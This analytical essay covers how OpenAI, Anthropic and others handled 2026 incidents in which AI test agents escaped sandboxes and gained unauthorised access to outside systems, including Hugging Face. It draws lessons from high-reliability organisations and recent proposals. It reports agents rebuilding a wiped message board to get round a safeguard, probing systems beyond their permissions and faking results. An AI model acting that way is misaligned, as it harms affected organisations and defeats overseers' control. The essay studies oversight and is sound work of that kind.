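On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

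*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case and any incident. The board-level Safety and Security Committee can see the documents.

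The dissent report could have helped in early July. Its author would have had a reason to ask other teams what they had seen the agents do, and might have heard about the message board. Giving each reviewer a veto gives one worried executive more power than they have under OpenAI's usual arrangement, in which advisers recommend and the chief executive decides. But the requirement applies to training, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during tests. The requirement might still have prevented the attack indirectly, since agents had first learned to use the package store in this way during training.

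OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the proposal. News reports do not mention a safety case or name the person who approved the restart. OpenAI had said it was still putting the guidelines into practice internally, so the restart did not break a settled rule, but it was an obvious occasion to publish a first safety case. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a requirement.

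Also on 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The restart on 1 October covered training and internal use, so it did not reverse this decision. Here OpenAI seems to have acted on a bad test result before a release, even though the product was nearly ready and customers would have paid for it.

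### What Anthropic found in its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests without waiting for a victim to identify it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, and disclosed a fourth in September.

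The incidents went back to April, so Anthropic had missed them for up to three months. Spot checks would have been unlikely to find them. If each of the four had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. Finding them probably required searching every transcript, and Anthropic apparently had no pressing reason to do that until a competitor got into trouble. The fourth incident also shows that a search can miss things, particularly when the searchers don't know exactly what to look for.

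Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in a post on 31 August. There is less public evidence about how it reached that decision than about OpenAI's choices. Nobody has published a similar timeline of which Anthropic employees saw what, so its record may look better partly because outsiders know less about it. Anthropic is known to have failed to notice the problem, but it is unclear whether anyone at the company had raised a concern that went no further.

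Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such disclosures can be useful to the whole industry, even when they embarrass the company making them. OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' activity and, as a result, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

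### Which forum prompted each step

Companies rarely explain whose reaction they were worried about. The order of events can suggest an answer to some extent, though they may have been worried about more than one audience at once.

| Step | Most likely prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilds the package store, 5 to 6 July | Managers | An important internal service had failed |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | Managers | The company had an internal alert but had not yet connected it to Hugging Face |
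| OpenAI admits its role, 21 July | The victim, and possibly the law | Hugging Face had gone public and reported the attack to law enforcement |
| OpenAI invites METR and Redwood, late July | Peers | OpenAI chose respected researchers who could judge its account of the agents |
| Anthropic searches its records, late July | Peers | The search followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report, 26 August | The victim, peers, press and the law | Hugging Face had published its own findings, and state officials were investigating |
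| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Managers, and possibly the government | A model had gained internet access, and agents had earlier probed US government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Managers | Internal tests went badly |

When work was stopped, it was usually managers who stopped it, while outsiders did more to make the companies explain themselves. This roughly matches the powers each group has. Hugging Face could not switch off an OpenAI test, but it could describe the attack in public and ask for an explanation. OpenAI's managers could have stopped the test in June without explaining why.

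The cause is least certain for the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites, while OpenAI emphasised the configuration error. It is also not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the stops. OpenAI says it reviewed the repairs through its established safety governance processes, but even if the committee took part in that review, it may have had little to do with the decision to halt.

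### Why did OpenAI act in July and not in June?

Visible harm is the simplest explanation for the different responses. The May sighting had no known victim, and the team's information led to no action. The June alert had no known victim either, and the test continued. In early July, OpenAI's own service crashed, and the company responded within a day, but mainly by repairing the service. Once OpenAI knew it had harmed Hugging Face, it stopped far more work.

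The timing does not fit perfectly, though. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, when it says it still had no indication of a link to Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, so the company could see that it was itself being harmed. News three days earlier of an attack by an unidentified AI agent may also have made staff more suspicious.

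Legal exposure explains less about OpenAI's decision to stop the tests. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the August report, according to Axios, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's investigation also became public in August. OpenAI had stopped the tests a month earlier. Its executives could still have anticipated legal trouble, especially after Hugging Face contacted law enforcement. OpenAI also brought in outside lawyers during its response, and they may have influenced what it published. But cautious lawyers would probably not have volunteered that early signals "should have" led to a faster response, so legal fears did not determine everything OpenAI published.

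Commercial cost does not seem to explain the delay. OpenAI went two weeks without some of its most important training, but it did not stop one test on 27 June, which would have cost far less. The model mainly responsible was also for internal research and not for sale. Still, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, and according to The New York Times, executives had told employees that testing had to keep up with release dates. An on-call engineer could have felt that pressure even if stopping the test would have benefited the company.

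Better procedure can't explain why OpenAI acted in July, because the company introduced its new rules afterwards. Its response in September is a fairer test, and suggests that it had learned something. After a model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused much more work than it had after the July crash, even though nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. It then spent 11 days looking for other ways a model could get out before restarting.

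OpenAI may have become more careful only because it was under close scrutiny. By September, it faced state investigations, a Senate inquiry and constant press coverage, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had just endorsed slower development. NASA's caution after Challenger did not last. OpenAI's response to a harmless-looking alert shortly before a profitable launch, when outside attention is low, would be much better evidence of how well the new rules work.

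Visible harm therefore best explains the change between June and July, and better procedure probably explains part of the September response. Legal exposure seems to have influenced OpenAI's explanations more than its first decision to stop. These judgements rest on a handful of events at one company, and several pressures increased at the same time.

### The warnings outsiders never hear about

A larger problem with this evidence is that cases often become public because they caused visible harm, so a record made up largely of public accidents will make it look as if companies act only after such harm. The Hugging Face case became well known because the warnings failed and another company suffered. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the agents would have lost a few days of work and the public might never have heard of them.

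Suppose two developers each receive 100 serious warnings a year. The first acts on 95 in time and ignores five, while the second acts on 50 and ignores the other 50. At each company, two of the ignored problems cause public accidents. Outsiders see those accidents, but not the 95 warnings the first company handled or the 48 the second ignored without visible damage, so they can't tell that the second ignored ten times as many.

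Some cases in which a developer prevented harm become public, usually because the company discloses them or somebody tells a journalist. IT Brief UK described a model that OpenAI had returned to limited internal use under new controls. The model had, among other things, unsuccessfully probed computing environments belonging to other OpenAI employees. OpenAI seems to have restricted it without waiting for someone outside the company to be harmed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case, known mainly through a newspaper. These examples show that developers sometimes act early, but not how often, because companies have more reason to publicise a sensible decision than a warning they overruled.

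The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and study the training data. Such investigations would reveal more about why models misbehave, but investigators would also need access to staff messages to find out how companies treat warnings. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover those messages.

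Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers record important decisions, and any challenges to them, before acting, and publish how many decisions were challenged, changed or stopped. This would help with both missing groups. They argue that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of emergency stops, since a company that listens early should need fewer stops.

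A company could easily manipulate such numbers if it decided what counted as a challenge. It could record many trivial objections that it accepted and leave out the serious one it ignored. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a better starting point, because monitoring software records each alert before anyone decides how to respond. The company could publish the number of severe alerts, how many its staff dismissed as false, how many led to a pause and how long each pause took. An outside assessor could check a random sample of the dismissed alerts, including those that caused no harm.

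## What high-reliability organisations do differently

When OpenAI's security responders found AI agents moving through the company's network on 27 June, they advised that the test could continue. On the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor can stop all flying without asking anyone, and has a duty to do so when circumstances call for it. Researchers at Berkeley began studying carriers in the 1980s to learn how such organisations avoid disaster. They also studied air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company whose sites included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations because they ran hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their conditions would suggest.

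### Who decides on a carrier deck

An aircraft carrier's crew is young and always changing. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that almost the whole crew leaves within about 40 months and that half the officers change every year. The manuals forbid actions that caused past accidents but give little guidance on running the flight deck as a whole. New sailors learn how to do that from their colleagues, particularly chief petty officers, who are experienced specialists and move between similar ships.

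The ship is officially a steep hierarchy, and the researchers often saw the salutes and formal orders they expected. But during flight operations people behaved more like colleagues, because events on deck move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Officers may later review and even criticise a sailor's decision to stop flying, but they do not punish him if he was wrong. If he was right, they often congratulate him publicly.

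In a 1991 paper, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described three ways of working in high-reliability organisations. In quiet periods, decisions follow rank. When the pace rises, the people with the relevant skill take the lead, whatever their rank. In air traffic control, for example, colleagues gather behind a busy controller and watch for anything he might miss. In an emergency such as a fire, everyone takes on a role they have rehearsed.

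A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson noticed that he had lost a tool while aircraft were waiting to land. A jet engine can suck in a loose tool and fail. He reported the loss, officers sent the aircraft to bases on land, and the crew searched the deck. The next day the officers commended him at a ceremony, although he had lost the tool himself. The stop worked because he recognised the danger, the officers believed him at once and the aircraft could land elsewhere. OpenAI's responders may well have had the authority to stop the test in June, but they did not recognise the danger, so the carrier's rule would not have been enough by itself.

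These organisations also rely on redundancy, so that another person or part can do a job if the first one fails. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the crew must adjust the cables that stop a landing aircraft to suit its weight. Several people confirm the setting, and the officer guiding the pilot can still send the aircraft round again. Redundancy can give false confidence, though, if each checker assumes that somebody else has looked properly.

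Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Good organisation can't explain the whole decline, because the Navy also introduced safer decks, better landing aids and more reliable aircraft, and had far fewer aircraft by 2015.

### Perrow: some accidents are built in

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

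Perrow thought that no organisation could manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control because there is no time to improvise. The Berkeley findings challenge this, because aircraft carriers seemed to manage both by switching between the two ways of working. But a crew can switch only if it realises that it is in an emergency, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not realise this.

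Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both schools on engineering grounds, noting that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that one mistake need not cause a collision. An AI developer's sandboxes serve the same purpose, but at OpenAI the shared package store connected agents that the company meant to keep apart. Restoring that separation may help more than asking staff to be more alert.

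### Sagan: close calls with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental war or nuclear explosion and so looked like a good case for the optimists. He searched the archives and found a long series of close calls.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to launch interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

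Redundancy also caused danger. To guard against false alarms, the Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons in the air near Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders in America could have lost contact with Thule and wrongly suspected a Soviet attack.

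Sagan found that politics and secrecy often kept the military from learning from accidents and near misses. Units hid mistakes that might damage their reputations, investigators blamed operators for design faults, and classification kept commands from learning about each other's problems. AI developers' secrecy about their models could prevent learning in the same way.

### The defenders' reply, and the trouble with picking winners

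La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had described how some organisations did unusually well, and had never claimed that these organisations were free of error or could prevent every accident. La Porte called them "unlikely, demanding and at risk" in the title of a 1996 paper. Defenders of their work can also object that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, since even after 50 safe years a supporter can say that the accident is yet to come.

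The original studies have a more serious weakness because the researchers chose organisations for their good records. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year. After 20 years, about 67 will have had none, by luck alone. A researcher who visited only those 67 would find many good habits and might credit them for the lack of disasters. Perrow's approach has the opposite problem because he started with systems that had failed.

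Luck is a poor explanation for the safety of aircraft carriers, because crews make so many landings that a dangerous ship would soon have accidents. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues reported that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. One ship is limited evidence, but it suggests that the training mattered.

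The studies also covered only parts of each organisation. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges that these parts may not represent the whole. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's jobs, and good practice on deck is little evidence of how admirals choose a mission. The book also suggests that such organisations probably keep some obsolete routines, like the gun crew in an old story whose drill still included a man to hold the horses. A developer that copied all of their practices would therefore probably adopt some obsolete ones.

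### Testing the transfer to AI developers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works often warn against copying nuclear institutions directly, because AI is software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show what will not work. The table applies this approach to five conditions that helped the high-reliability organisations.

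| Condition | In the organisations studied | At a frontier AI developer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known hazards** | Crews know most of the ways a landing can go wrong | Staff know some hazards, such as sandbox escapes, but discover others only after training a model | Holds in part |
| **Stable technology** | Crews change a proven method only after another unit has shown an improvement | A new major model arrives every few months | Fails |
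| **Frequent feedback** | A landing succeeds or fails within seconds | Agents' everyday misbehaviour leaves many records, but catastrophes leave none to learn from | Could be built for agents |
| **Tolerance of lost output** | Officers can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere | Companies have paused work for days or weeks, at some cost against competitors | Holds for short stops |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Referees judge a carrier's exercises, and federal inspectors work at nuclear plants | Assessors see part of the work, and none is known to have the power to stop it | Could be built |

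#### Hazards and technology

Nuclear regulators know enough about reactors to set numerical limits on risk. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites a requirement that designers show core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. It suggests similar limits for AI, giving a risk below 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons purely as an illustration. Nobody has the accident records or the understanding of AI models to calculate such a risk reliably.

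Unlike a worn cable, AI agents can also respond to a safeguard by trying to get past it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in July, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A developer therefore can't assume that a check that worked on the last model will work on the next.

The Navy has adopted major changes in technology, including jets and angled decks, over years. When a carrier returns from a refit, the crew spends weeks handling individual aircraft before gradually adding more. AI developers could copy this gradual approach even though their technology keeps changing. A company could run ten agents on a new model and read everything they did before running 1,000.

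#### Feedback, lost output and scrutiny

Developers can already get frequent feedback from their agents' records if staff or monitoring software read enough of them. But these records can't show whether a model will help someone start an epidemic, because a company can't let that happen repeatedly in order to learn from it.

How much lost output an AI developer can tolerate depends on the decision. Stopping one test has little effect on output, and even OpenAI's 11-day pause did not ruin the company. Holding back a finished model for a year is harder to tolerate because the developer could lose customers to competitors that release theirs. The Navy does not face that risk when a carrier stops flying for an afternoon.

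Outside scrutiny is the condition that governments could most easily create, by giving AI assessors the kind of regulatory backing that INPO had.

The carrier's methods fit running agents day to day in training and tests much better than deciding whether to release a model with a new and dangerous ability. In daily work, staff can see small failures, stop easily and try again. A release is closer to the admiral's choice of mission, which the Berkeley researchers did not study.

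### Can a company install a safety culture?

An organisation's safety culture is the shared habits and assumptions that shape how its people treat danger, including what they report and whom they believe. The term became common after nuclear experts used it in analysing the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Wasil and colleagues propose letting a developer present its safety culture to a regulator as part of the evidence that it keeps risks acceptably low.

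In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against treating culture as a component. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism that engineers often talk about culture as if they could install it like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture makes it acceptable to raise a concern, but authority and incentives determine whether the concern changes anything.

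Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department that could identify a serious threat, but the bank apparently did not want to hear about it. Its risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, bond losses linked to rising rates helped set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Kroll and colleagues also doubt the value of official dissenters. They cite experiments in which asking someone to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was insincere. OpenAI's requirement for a dissent report on each training run could have the same problem. It would work better if the company assigned the report to someone who had real doubts.

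Their warning is convincing, but it could discourage companies from doing simple things that help. The Navy's rule against punishing a mistaken stop is specific enough for another organisation to adopt. The paper itself describes a similarly specific rule from the technology industry, called an error budget. Managers agree in advance how much downtime an online service may have. An uptime target of 99.9 per cent, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once a team has used that up, it delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually override the limit, but they must then go through a written review.

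Engineers do not have to argue for each delay, because managers accepted the error budget before they knew which launch it would hold up. An AI developer could likewise agree in advance to stop a type of test after a set number of unexplained sandbox escapes. However, downtime costs an internet company money, which gives it a financial reason to respect the budget. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure is needed where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

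The paper's evidence also comes mostly from disasters. A company that rushes its work and discourages bad news is probably more dangerous, but a list of failures can't show how many such companies never had an accident. The paper also rejects concern about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and places the danger in the whole system of people and machines. The Hugging Face attack supports that emphasis, since poor monitoring and a shared service made it possible. But the agents' persistence also mattered, and it would still matter with better organisation.

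### Named owners, tested stops and two clocks

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that every consequential decision, including an instruction that an AI agent carries out repeatedly, should have a named person who can be asked about it afterwards. Each company would also publish who can stop its systems and whether anyone has used that power or tested it in front of independent observers, even if neither has happened.

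The case for testing shutdown procedures is strong. A drill might have revealed earlier that OpenAI could not reliably find every running copy of a model it wanted to shut down. It could also show how long it takes to stop a run and whether the person on duty at 3 a.m. knows she is allowed to do so.

The third part of the proposal is to publish, for each new generation of models, how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review it defined beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, so that unresolved problems do not pile up from one model to the next. They do not claim that any ratio between the two durations is safe.

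Published review times could mislead readers who assume a short review is a good one, because the easiest way to shorten a review is to check less. Outsiders would learn more from a list of unfinished checks, or from the time between a first warning and a proper assessment of it. The paper also suggests recording that time, which was about two months at OpenAI.

The evidence behind the proposal is thin. It cites 50 older mechanisms, from juries to stock-market circuit breakers. According to the proposal, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But these are rules that people still remember, and many others may have begun the same way and disappeared, which is again the problem of picking winners. The proposal presents the examples as illustrations and does not claim that any would work for AI. It also discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing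 decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

Publishing names and times would still take little effort, and a company could do it without waiting for its competitors. The stronger part of the plan is a supervisor who can halt certain actions and is outside the chief executive's control. That needs a contract at first and eventually a law.

### Would people hide from blame or stop too much?

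Naming individuals may make them more careful about their reputations than about safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A named executive could similarly choose whatever is easiest to defend, or ask staff not to send her awkward results. High-reliability organisations usually investigate accidents to improve the system rather than mainly to punish people, which seems to conflict with naming individuals.

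The two can coexist if reviewers judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. They would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. This is hard because a warning looks much clearer to people who know that a disaster followed. It would help if reviewers read the record before learning the outcome.

It also matters who is named as responsible. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a cyclist, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. Kroll and colleagues use the case to show how the person nearest a machine can be blamed for the failure of a whole system. Naming the on-call engineer who let OpenAI's test continue would repeat that mistake, because the executive who decided how closely to monitor the tests had more control over the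 risk.

The other objection is that people would stop work too often if doing so were easy. The time lost depends mainly on how long each stop lasts. Suppose 50 employees each make one mistaken stop a year. If every stop lasts four hours, the company loses just over eight days. If every stop leads to a three-week investigation, it loses almost three years of working time across its projects. A stopping rule that suits tests would therefore be unworkable for releases unless far fewer people could use it.

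Too few stops may be a more likely problem than too many, because employees have reasons to hesitate even if nobody is allowed to punish them. Institutions hesitate too. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI developer could let many employees order a stop of a few hours and require a named senior person who isn't responsible for the launch date to decide in writing whether work restarts.
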